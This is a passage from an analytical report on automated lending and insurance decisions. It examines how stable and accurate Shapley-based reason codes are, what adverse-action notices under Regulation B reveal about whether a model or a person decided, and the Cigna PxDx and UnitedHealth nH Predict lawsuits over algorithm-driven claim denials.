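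Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they could also calculate reasons from the true relationship between credit records and default. With the comparison group held constant, the fitted model and the true relationship gave the same leading reason for 93.2 percent of applicants.

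They describe one applicant who had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The table shows how much each group of variables contributes to her extra risk, in log odds. Negative numbers count in her favor. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Group of variables | Compared with random people who barely passed | Compared with similar people who barely passed |
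|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Credit card use | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used an average of 53 percent of their credit, so her card use did not count against her. The similar people had all been delinquent but used only 27 percent. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. Still, everyone in both groups barely passed, so a lender could plausibly present either calculation as a version of the first Regulation B method.

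File age is the second-largest contribution in the random comparison, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built the simulation so that a young file lowered the risk of people with high utilization, which made an old file count against her. Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." A notice that listed "length of credit history" could therefore be accurate, but she would almost certainly take it to mean that her history was too short.

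### Correlated variables and grouped codes

Variables are correlated when they tend to move together, as a card balance and utilization do. Correlation causes problems for the Shapley calculation, which switches variables between the applicant's values and the baseline values one at a time. The model may end up scoring someone with a $16,000 balance, a $29,000 limit and 27 percent utilization, though that balance and limit imply 55 percent. No real applicant could have this combination, so the model's output for it may mean little.

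One solution is to fill in the missing variables with values that are realistic given the known ones. But this method can attribute part of the score to a variable the model never uses, because that variable is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that named this variable as a reason would have trouble showing that it was a factor "actually scored."

Reason codes can also understate a problem that the model measures with several correlated variables. Suppose six measures of late payment each add 0.5 to an applicant's risk, while a single measure of utilization adds 2. Utilization comes first if the lender ranks the variables individually, but payment history comes first, with a total of 3, if the lender combines the six measures under one code.

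Most lenders with large models have to combine variables, since nobody could write a useful notice from a list of a thousand inputs. Here too, the order of the steps matters, because the Shapley value of a group does not generally equal the sum of the values of its variables, as Sudjianto and Burakov warn. For example, a model might add 6 units of risk only when an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a recent late payment together. Calculated separately, each variable gets 2, so the two card variables add up to 4. If the lender groups the card variables first, the group and the late payment get 3 each. If another factor is worth 3.5, the card variables are the leading reason under the first calculation, and the other factor is the leading reason under the second.

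A broad code can also leave out the fact an applicant most needs. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the credit card group contains the balance, the limit and utilization, so a large contribution from the group doesn't show which of the three to name.

Changing how a variable is presented to the explanation software has a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical vendor that fears a lawsuit because its explanations give age a large role. The vendor keeps the same model but sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before generating the explanation. This makes age appear less important in the explanation for an applicant named Ann, even though the model treats her exactly as before. The paper also shows the effect for a person in US census data. If a protected characteristic disappears from a firm's explanations,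 an assessor should check whether the firm changed the model or only the categories.

An assessor can examine these choices by requesting the definition of the baseline, the table that assigns variables to codes, and the dated history of changes to both. An insurer that produces codes with its scores makes similar choices, although Regulation B covers only credit.

### Whether the same application gets the same codes

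Calculating Shapley values exactly can require very many model runs. With six groups of variables, Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 runs for each comparison person. With 20 groups, the same method would need more than a million. General-purpose software therefore usually estimates the values from random samples, and a second estimate may differ from the first.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much SHAP's explanations of the same prediction differ. SHAP is the most widely used family of tools for estimating Shapley values. The researchers explained each prediction five times with the same model and applicant, each time drawing a new sample of 100 baseline records, the sample size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use.

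For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the leading factor differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0 percent. The factor with the largest average effect across the five runs came first in only 70.2 percent of them. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset, that figure was about 96 to 97 percent. The researchers think rankings on Give Me Some Credit were less stable because several factors had effects of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

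Even on German Credit, an individual applicant could get very different explanations from one run to the next. In one example, the top three factors were the amount requested, existing credit lines and loan length in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

These figures are good evidence that a lender shouldn't rely on a single run with default settings, but they don't estimate how many adverse-action notices are wrong. Hwang and colleagues ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, while a notice lists only those that hurt the applicant. They also explained individual variables, while a lender that explains a few groups of variables can avoid sampling the combinations.

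A lender can make its codes repeatable by fixing the random sample, but the choice of sample still influences which factor comes first. Hwang and colleagues found a related problem with a technique that replaces the baseline records with a few typical profiles. Its results barely changed from run to run, but on Give Me Some Credit its top factors often differed from those calculated with all the training data. An auditor who tests only whether the software gives the same answer twice would miss this difference.

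Codes can also change when a lender retrains its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models predicted default about equally well. The customer's credit limit was the most important variable in 96 models and the second most important in the other 4. But a variable from the middle of the list, whether the customer had carried a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

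Lin and Wang also calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings that runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.9775. That figure mostly reflects the variables that are always near the top or bottom, and it describes their importance across all customers, so it doesn't prove that a bank's explanations to individual customers are stable. A variable that ranks 30th overall can easily be the main reason for one person's low score. The ranking might also have been steadier if Lin and Wang had combined related variables, since they had split each month's repayment status into several.

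### The CFPB's findings on auto lenders

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on auto lenders that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law when they refused applicants based on a model's score. The lenders also had not validated that their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

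The examiners told the lenders to test and validate those methods. The lenders updated their policies and sent reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication.

These findings show that at least one lender was sending out reasons it had not properly checked, but not that the reasons were false. They also give no basis for estimating how common the problem is, because the agency uses the plural even when a finding concerns a single company, to protect the company's identity.

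The publication relied partly on two circulars that the agency withdrew later in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither the withdrawal nor a 2026 change to Regulation B altered the notice requirements or the commentary's requirement that reasons be accurate.

Telling a lender to validate its reasons does not define what counts as a successful test. Two common tests can give opposite results. One removes the factors named in the notice and checks whether the predicted risk falls. The other keeps those factors, replaces everything else with baseline values, and checks whether the predicted risk stays high.

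Suppose a model adds the same 4 units of risk whether an applicant has high utilization, a short credit history, or both. An applicant with both gets a notice that names only utilization. One way to test the notice is to replace her utilization with a good value. The notice fails this test because her short history still triggers the full penalty. Another test keeps only her high utilization, and the notice passes because the full penalty remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that three widely used measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model can conflict in this way. They conclude that a firm has to justify its choice of measure for the particular use. An assessor who receives a validation report should therefore check which test was used before interpreting the result.

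### From the score to the decision

Even an accurate reason code is weak evidence of who decided. If the bank lowered its cutoff from 255 to 200, the applicant with 205 points would qualify. But if the bank selects reasons by comparing her with all applicants, her codes would still be delinquencies, utilization, file age and inquiries, in that order. The codes cannot show whether the score led to a refusal, because she would have the same codes if she were approved.

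The codes are equally uninformative about the reviewer, because the system produces them with the score whether or not anyone opens the file. The applicant's record contains the same four codes whether the system declines her automatically or an underwriter studies the application for half an hour and declines it because the employer has never heard of her. If the underwriter finds a good reason to approve her, the codes remain in the log beside the override.

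Research on the accuracy of reason codes doesn't fill this gap. Shanklin and colleagues expressly consider only refusals made by a model and its cutoff, and set aside any human involvement. Assuming that no human was involved is reasonable in a study of explanations, but an assessor of delegation has to prove it.

Reason codes help with part of the score test because they indicate what would have changed the score. The assessor needs other evidence, such as the outcomes of similar applicants on either side of the cutoff, to establish whether a different score would have changed the decision.

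### When reviewers repeat the codes

Reason codes become more useful when the log also contains the reviewer's own stated reasons. An assessor can compare the two lists:

Code match rate = declined files in which the reviewer's reasons repeat the model's leading codes in the same order ÷ all files the reviewer declined

Suppose an underwriter declined 120 referred applications and gave three reasons for each, and in 114 of them, or 95 percent, her reasons were the model's top three codes in the model's order. Three reasons can be ordered in six ways, so if she had chosen the same three codes each time but ordered them at random, only about 20 applications would have matched.

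Some agreement is natural, because the underwriter and the model use the same credit record. Almost anyone would list a recent default before two inquiries. A fairer comparison is with colleagues who review the same files without seeing the codes. If they reproduce the codes in order in only 30 of the 120 files, her 114 matches are strong evidence that she took her reasons from the screen.

The explanation may be innocent. The system might fill in the reason field automatically, or the bank might tell underwriters to copy the codes so that its notices are consistent. Regulation B also has a specific rule on the reasons given by lenders that combine a score with human judgment. The assessor should ask to see the screen and the staff instructions before drawing conclusions about an individual underwriter.

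High-side overrides, in which an underwriter declines an application the model recommended approving, offer a quick check on the recorded reasons. The underwriter presumably had a reason that did not come from the model. If her stated reasons still match the model's reason codes, the reason field probably records what the software supplied and is poor evidence of what any reviewer thought.

A change in how a bank selects codes provides a better test of whether underwriters copy them. Suppose the bank switches on June 1 from comparing applicants with people near the cutoff to comparing them with everyone. The model, the cutoff and the applicants' finances stay the same, but for people like the applicant in the scorecard example, the leading code changes from utilization to delinquencies. An underwriter who reads the files for herself has no reason to change her mind that week. If her leading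 reason makes the same switch in similar files, she is almost certainly copying the code. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a change of comparison group altered the leading reason for nearly a third of declined applicants, so a busy lender could have hundreds of files to compare.

Reason codes that don't fit the facts are also revealing. If an underwriter cites "length of credit history" for declining an applicant whose credit report lists an account opened 24 years ago, she probably didn't get that reason from the report. A few such files are more informative than many in which the model named a problem any reader would have noticed.

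All of this is evidence about where the reasons came from, but an underwriter could decide an application herself and then copy the codes to save time. The case that she also took the decision from the model is much stronger if the log shows she opened no documents, or if her approvals jump sharply at the score cutoff. It is weaker if reviewers who hadn't seen the score would have declined the same people.

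A reason that the model could not have produced is evidence that a person reviewed the file. If an underwriter writes that the dates on two pay slips overlap, and the log shows that she opened both, she almost certainly examined the file. She may not have changed the outcome, though, because the applicant's score may have been so low that the bank would have declined the application anyway.

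## What adverse-action notices show about who decided

An adverse-action notice must give the reasons for the lender's decision, not just the reason codes for a score. When a US lender uses both a scoring model and human reviewers, those reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An assessor can therefore compare each notice with the decision log. If the log shows that an underwriter refused the loan but the notice lists only factors from the model, the lender has probably either sent the wrong reasons or overstated what the underwriter did.

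### What the notice must contain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an adverse-action notice must state what the lender did, give the lender's name and address, summarize the ban on credit discrimination and name the responsible federal agency. The reasons must be specific. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for examiners, the lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

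If a lender tells a refused applicant only that she may ask for the reasons, it must give her 60 days to ask and then has 30 days to reply. It might therefore not write down its reasons until about three months after the refusal. An assessor should check who wrote the statement and what they worked from, because a clerk who copies the reason codes from the file two months later may not know the underwriter's reasoning.

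The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties if the lender relied even partly on a credit report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries.

One letter can contain two similar lists: the lender's reasons for refusing and the key factors in the credit score. The CFPB says the key factors can't replace the reasons for the refusal. An assessor who wants to know who decided should start with the lender's reasons, because an underwriter may have refused the application over something that never affected the score.

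Standard wording can also mislead. In the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms*, one letter says the applicant's request "was carefully considered," and another refers to "carefully reviewing your application." Software can print either phrase on a refusal that no person saw. A sample letter for scored applications does disclose that a credit scoring system processed the application, which didn't earn enough points. But lenders may write their own letters, so the absence of this disclosure doesn't show that a person decided.

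The sample letters also state that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision," even when the lender refused the applicant because of a bureau score. SCHUFA made much the same argument to the CJEU about its own scores and lost.

### Insurers' notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that this includes insurers. A car insurer that charges a customer more because of her credit report must tell her which bureau supplied it. It is less clear whether the insurer must also disclose a score, because the act defines a credit score as a prediction of how someone will handle credit, and an insurer could argue that a score designed to predict claims doesn't meet that definition.

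In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court considered when insurers have to send these notices. Customers sued Safeco and GEICO for not sending notices with their first car insurance quotes. The Court held that a first quote can be an adverse action, but only if the insurer charged more than it would have without considering the credit report. This is close to the score test, with a neutral score as the point of comparison. GEICO would have offered one plaintiff the same terms with a neutral score, so it owed him no notice, although he might have paid less with a better score.

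If an insurer follows this ruling, a notice is good evidence that the credit report raised the customer's premium. The lack of a notice is much weaker evidence that credit didn't matter, as the GEICO plaintiff's case shows. An assessor should also ask which customers the insurer sends notices to, because a cautious firm might send them to everyone.

Federal law doesn't require the insurer to give the principal reasons for its own decision, though state insurance law may. Notices about denied health claims follow other rules, including Medicare's. Comparing the reasons in a notice with the decision log therefore works best for lenders.

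### One applicant at three banks

A rule in the official commentary on Regulation B makes lenders' notices evidence of who decided. If a lender decides by human judgment, the CFPB requires the notice to give reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision." If the lender combines a model with human judgment, the reasons must "come from the component of the system that the applicant failed."

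Suppose a woman applies for a credit card at three banks that use the same model and scores 655 at each. Her reason codes are high utilization, a recent late payment and the number of recent inquiries. She stated an income of $90,000, but her pay slips support only $62,000. All three banks refuse her.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Declines every score below 660 automatically | Passes scores of 640 or above, then has an underwriter check income | Refers scores from 640 to 679 to an underwriter, who decides |
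| What happened | The system declined her | She passed the score, and the underwriter declined her over the pay slips | The score left the case open, and the underwriter declined her after reviewing the file |
| Reasons the notice should give | High utilization; recent delinquency; number of recent inquiries | Unable to verify income | High utilization; recent delinquency; number of recent inquiries; unable to verify income |

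Bank A can't give her income as a reason, because its model didn't score the pay slips and nobody read them. Bank B can't list the model's codes just because they are in the file, since she passed the model's screening. Its underwriter could still cite the late payment if he considered it himself, even though the model also counted it. Bank C has to draw its reasons from both the model and the underwriter's review.

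Her reason codes are the same at all three banks, but the notices show which stage she failed, if the banks write them correctly.

Suppose Bank C's underwriter clicks "decline" without opening anything, and the notice gives only the three codes. The notice may accurately state why she was refused, but it contradicts the bank's claim that an underwriter judged her application. If he did judge it, the notice should include at least one factor he reviewed.

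Some banks also have rules that decline an application automatically because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy. The notice must then name that fact. An assessor needs a list of these rules, because they might otherwise mistake "bankruptcy" on a notice for an underwriter's reason.

### Running a mismatch test

An assessor can test a sample of notices by checking whether the model documentation lists each reason as a scored factor, and whether the decision log shows that the reviewer opened a document containing it. Some reasons will pass both checks, such as a late payment that counts in the score and also appears in a credit report the reviewer opened.

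| Route recorded in the log | The notice is a mismatch if |
|---|---|
| System declined on the score | It gives a reason the model didn't score |
| Applicant passed the score, reviewer declined | It gives a reason that wasn't in any document the reviewer opened |
| Score fell in the gray zone, reviewer declined | It has no scored reason, or no reason from a document the reviewer opened |
| System declined under an automatic rule | It doesn't name the fact that triggered the rule |

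The assessor can then calculate a rate for each route:

Mismatch rate = mismatched notices ÷ notices tested on that route

Suppose a bank uses all of the first three routes, and an assessor tests 100 notices from each. The assessor finds 1 mismatch among the automatic declines, 3 among applicants who passed the score and 64 in the gray zone. In all 64, the notice gives only the model's codes, and the underwriter opened neither the credit report nor the pay slips. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so this probably happened in more than half of the bank's gray-zone refusals.

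The bank's letter software can evidently print an underwriter's reasons, because only 3 of the notices to applicants who had passed the score were wrong. If the software printed the model's codes on every notice whatever the underwriter wrote, as the bank might claim, most of those notices would have been wrong too. If both groups of cases go through the same screen and letter template, the most likely explanation is that the underwriters had no reasons of their own in most of the 64 cases.

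If the assessor had instead found 60 mismatches among applicants who passed the score, the software would be the most likely cause. The bank would have a serious compliance problem, because it would be telling people they had failed on factors they had passed. But the assessor could then learn little about the bank's underwriters from the gray-zone notices.

A low mismatch rate is weak evidence of human judgment. An underwriter who opens the credit report for two seconds has opened a document that contains most of the model's reasons, so her notices will pass. The test therefore mainly catches reviewers who looked at nothing relevant. Comparing her reasons with those of colleagues who haven't seen the codes is a better test of whether she formed her own view. A small sample also limits the mismatch test, since an assessor who finds no mismatches in 60 notices can't rule out a true rate of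 up to about 5 percent.

The limited number of lines on the form can also create false mismatches. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons in total is unlikely to help an applicant, even when the reasons come from both a model and a person. If the software fills four lines with the model's codes first, the notice omits the underwriter's reason. The assessor should ask for the full list of reasons from before the software shortened it.

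The legal meaning of "judgmental" can also cause confusion. Under the CFPB's *Part 1002*, a scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if the lender bases it on data about past applicants, validates it and keeps revalidating it. The CFPB manual classes every other system as judgmental, including scoring models that don't meet the standards. This distinction mainly determines how a lender may use an applicant's age, but it also means that a bank whose model failed revalidation could correctly call its process judgmental even if no person took part.

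A compliance officer who runs the mismatch test internally may not be able to keep the results private. Regulation B protects some voluntary self-tests from disclosure to regulators and claimants, but only if they produce information that the lender couldn't get from its existing loan files, even by summarizing them. A blind review might have a better claim to this protection because it creates new decisions, provided that the lender designed it to check compliance with Regulation B and corrects any likely violations it finds.

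### What still binds lenders

In 2025, the CFPB withdrew some of its best-known guidance on notices, including the 2023 circular and, on May 12, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The 2022 circular addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The agency said a lender can't excuse a violation by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

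The withdrawals changed less than they might seem to, because the circulars mostly applied rules that exist elsewhere. The 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The act, as published on OpenJurist, accepts a statement of reasons only if it "contains the specific reasons" for the adverse action, and makes no exception for complex models.

| Point | Where it stands now |
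|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific | The act |
| Reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored | Regulation B commentary |
| Reasons must come from the component the applicant failed | Regulation B commentary |
| Ticking the closest reason on a sample form isn't enough if it's inaccurate | Appendix to Regulation B |
| An opaque model is no excuse | Withdrawn 2022 circular, but it follows from the act |
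| "Insufficient projected income" is probably inadequate if the model counted the applicant's profession | Withdrawn 2023 circular, as an example of the accuracy rule |

An assessor should cite the act, the regulation or the commentary in a finding, and use the circulars only as examples of how the agency once applied those sources. The rule on combined systems appears in the commentary and not in the act, so a court could read the act differently, though a lender that ignored the commentary would be taking a considerable risk.

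The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, lists sections 1002.9 on notices and 1002.12 on record retention among the provisions the agency did not change. The CFPB commentary still contains the rule on combined systems.

The amendments could nevertheless make evidence of who decided more important. Regulation B used to recognize the effects test, under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the regulation now says the act doesn't allow such claims, though lenders may not deliberately use neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics. Under the CFPB's reading, someone who challenges a refusal therefore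 has to prove intent, so it matters whether an underwriter chose to refuse her or a manager chose the model's criteria. The law firm adds that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow claims based on effects alone.

Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in federal court in Boston on October 29, 2026. The second case concerns the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and limits on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the plaintiffs win, lenders' duties on notices will stay the same.

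### When a lender gets the reasons wrong

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a man sued after the company refused him credit, telling him that his "credit references are insufficient." According to the opinion on Justia, he argued that the real grounds were his short credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing debts. The federal appeals court agreed that the notice was inadequate.

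The case shows why an assessor should not take a standard phrase literally. Someone who read only the letter would conclude that the company had looked at the applicant's references and found too few. That conclusion would be the wrong starting point for an inquiry into what the company's staff or scoring system had considered.

States can continue enforcement even if federal regulators lose interest. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate adverse-action notices. The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

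A borrower who wins a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal costs. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower.

A lender has a defense if an adverse-action notice gave the wrong reasons because of an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error. According to the CFPB manual, the lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it.

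This defense puts a lender with many gray-zone mismatches in a difficult position. The lender can argue that the notices were accurate and only the model's factors led to the refusals, but that undermines its claim that underwriters made the decisions. Or it can argue that the underwriters had other reasons that the software left out, but then it must produce those reasons and explain how reasonable procedures missed so many errors. An assessor should get the answer in writing before showing the lender the activity data, because the data may rule out one of these arguments.

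### What notices leave out

Neither federal law requires a notice to state whether a person took part in the decision. The notice also doesn't show how much the score mattered compared with other grounds. At Bank C, the applicant would see four reasons but couldn't tell from the notice whether the income problem alone would have led to the refusal. The lender must list the key factors behind a credit score in order of importance, but that order reflects their effect on the score, not on the decision.

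Approved applicants don't get adverse-action notices, so a collection of notices contains no low-side overrides, in which an underwriter approves someone the model would have declined. A bank's notices could therefore make its underwriters look passive even if they regularly made such overrides.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a smaller loan also doesn't count as adverse action if the applicant accepts it. A woman who asks for a $10,000 credit limit and accepts the $4,000 that the model recommends doesn't get a statement of reasons. Neither does someone who expressly withdraws an application before the notice is due. If a person applies to five lenders through a broker and accepts one offer, the other four don't have to explain their refusals.

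People who never formally apply are the hardest to trace. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that the lender's response determines whether an inquiry becomes an application. The bank owes no notice if a loan officer describes its usual income requirements and the caller gives up, but it does owe one if the officer evaluates the caller's finances and tells her that she doesn't qualify. The same reasoning suggests that a lender owes a notice when its website evaluates a visitor's data and turns her down, but not when the site only displays general criteria. An assessor should test the lender's online tools and ask what happens to the data people enter.

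Business credit has wider gaps. Companies with revenue above $1 million generally get written reasons only if they ask in writing. If they don't ask, the lender may discard its records 60 days after the decision. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that a rule issued in May 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit. Researchers therefore won't be able to search that data for suspicious patterns in the reasons, as they can with mortgages.

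### Whether short standard reasons are enough

Lenders have a reasonable case for keeping notices short. Most applicants would learn little from a list of 20 variables. Standard phrases also help lenders treat applicants consistently and reduce the risk that an employee will write something inaccurate. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that the rules are flexible in ways that may help lenders that use AI models. For example, a lender need not explain why a factor predicts repayment, and can add reasons that aren't on the sample forms.

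But a reason can be short and accurate. In the CFPB's example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references," a change of one word. Similarly, if a model lowers an applicant's score because of their profession, "type of occupation" is shorter and more accurate than "insufficient projected income." The sample letter for scored applications already includes "type of occupation."

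Vague reasons also defeat the purpose of the law. When Congress added the requirement in 1976, a Senate committee expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to learn why their credit was deficient, for example because they had recently changed jobs. A phrase broad enough to cover several facts does little to discourage discrimination or inform applicants. It also makes the mismatch test much less useful, because almost any document could support such a phrase.

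The strongest argument for brief notices is about what applicants can use, so it doesn't justify keeping a sparse internal record. A lender can send a letter with three or four plain reasons and still record whether each came from the model, a fixed rule or the reviewer. The lender already needs this information when it writes the letter to apply the rule on combined systems correctly.

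## Two health insurance cases over who denied the claims

The Regulation B rule that reasons must come from the component the applicant failed doesn't cover health insurance, so a dispute over who denied a medical claim depends more on the insurer's internal records and its promises to customers. Two proposed class actions in US federal courts show how useful such records are as evidence. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a system that matches medical procedures to diagnoses. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility.

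Neither court has decided whether a person or a tool denied the plaintiffs' claims. An assessor who cites these cases has to distinguish allegations that a party has yet to prove from facts that the other side has formally admitted and from findings that a judge or jury has made on the evidence. A judge who is asked to dismiss a case usually assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so a news report of the ruling can make an allegation look like a finding.

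### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna's coverage policy accepts for the procedure. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors signed off on the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files, although the company's plans promised that "a Medical Director" would make decisions on medical necessity.

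Their best-known figures come from a 2023 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

A full-time employee works about 320 hours in two months, so one doctor could have done all of this reviewing in less than a third of that time.

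ProPublica also reported that one Cigna doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A doctor working 160 hours that month would have had at most 9.6 seconds per claim. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, the 60,000 denials would have taken 20 hours.

These averages don't show what the doctors did with the time. A doctor could submit 500 denials in ten minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds each. She might have spent that time confirming that the coverage policy excludes a certain test for a certain diagnosis, then applied that judgment to 500 identical claims. Or she might have clicked once and left the screen open. Either way, she didn't consider whether any of the 500 patients had an unusual reason for needing the test.

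### What Cigna admits

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it has used PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary," but denied that PxDx is an algorithm. It also denied the entire paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures, without identifying which figure it considered wrong. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't provide an alternative.

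The admission is narrower than it seems, because Cigna calls PxDx a "claim review process," which can include doctors. Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment of claims that meet its criteria and sends the others to medical directors. A director could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

Cigna's description doesn't mention the patient's medical records. If it is complete, a director could follow the process exactly and still know nothing about the patient beyond what was on the bill. An assessor should ask which documents the process required a director to open, as well as how long the director took.

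A company spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that PxDx doesn't use AI, resembles software that other insurers and Medicare's administrators have used for years, and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures (*AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, 2025). Whether PxDx counts as AI has little bearing on who denied the claims.

The low cost of the claims is a better argument. The lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, was disputing a $198 bill for an ultrasound, and a doctor's careful review could easily cost a large part of that. Cigna also argues that its coverage policies rest on medical evidence, so a doctor can rely on them and work quickly. These are sensible reasons to automate simple claims. But they support the view that the denials were accurate and economical, while the plaintiffs' remaining legal claims are about whether a medical director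 made them.

### What the judge decided in March 2025

On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, never went through PxDx, which is an important point in Cigna's favor.

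Dr. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, declared that whenever PxDx review leads to a denial, the patient and the provider each receive a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Cigna's evidence was that it had no such letters for these three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that the company often concealed its use of PxDx, but they produced no evidence of this, so the judge accepted Cigna's account.

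That inference is only as reliable as the letter system. If the software failed to produce a letter for 2 percent of 300,000 denied claims, 6,000 claims would wrongly appear never to have gone through PxDx. An assessor with access to the insurer's systems can check this by sampling claims that PxDx flagged and counting how many have a letter on file. The letters can also hurt Cigna because, as the lawyer Henry Norwood told Bloomberg Government, they establish that the company used PxDx on the claims of everyone who received one.

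Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, says he learned of PxDx only from ProPublica's 2023 article, but the complaint describes a 2016 denial letter indicating that the system had reviewed his claim. The judge relied on that letter when he dismissed two of Rentsch's three legal claims as too late. He let the third continue because receiving a letter doesn't prove that Rentsch actually knew what Cigna was doing. Five weeks after the ruling, Cigna denied having sent the letter. The judge had relied on the plaintiffs' own description of the letter, without finding that it was genuine.

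The most quoted part of the ruling concerns the plan's words "by a Medical Director." Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd rejected this reading because, in his view, the plan's wording plainly doesn't allow an algorithm to decide while a doctor only "pushes the button." He was interpreting the plan on the assumption that the plaintiffs' account was true, and he did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button.

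He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and violated California's law on unfair competition.

The case is still in its pretrial stage. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) named only two plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. The parties asked the court to set deadlines of October 29, 2026, for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class and March 2027 for the last briefs on it. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The plaintiffs are sharing witness interviews with the plaintiffs in *Snyder*, a similar case under way against Cigna in Connecticut.

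### The case against UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs in *Lokken* are members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, or their estates. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians to end coverage of nursing care. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020.

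The plaintiffs based part of their case on reporting by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days. UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely "a guide."

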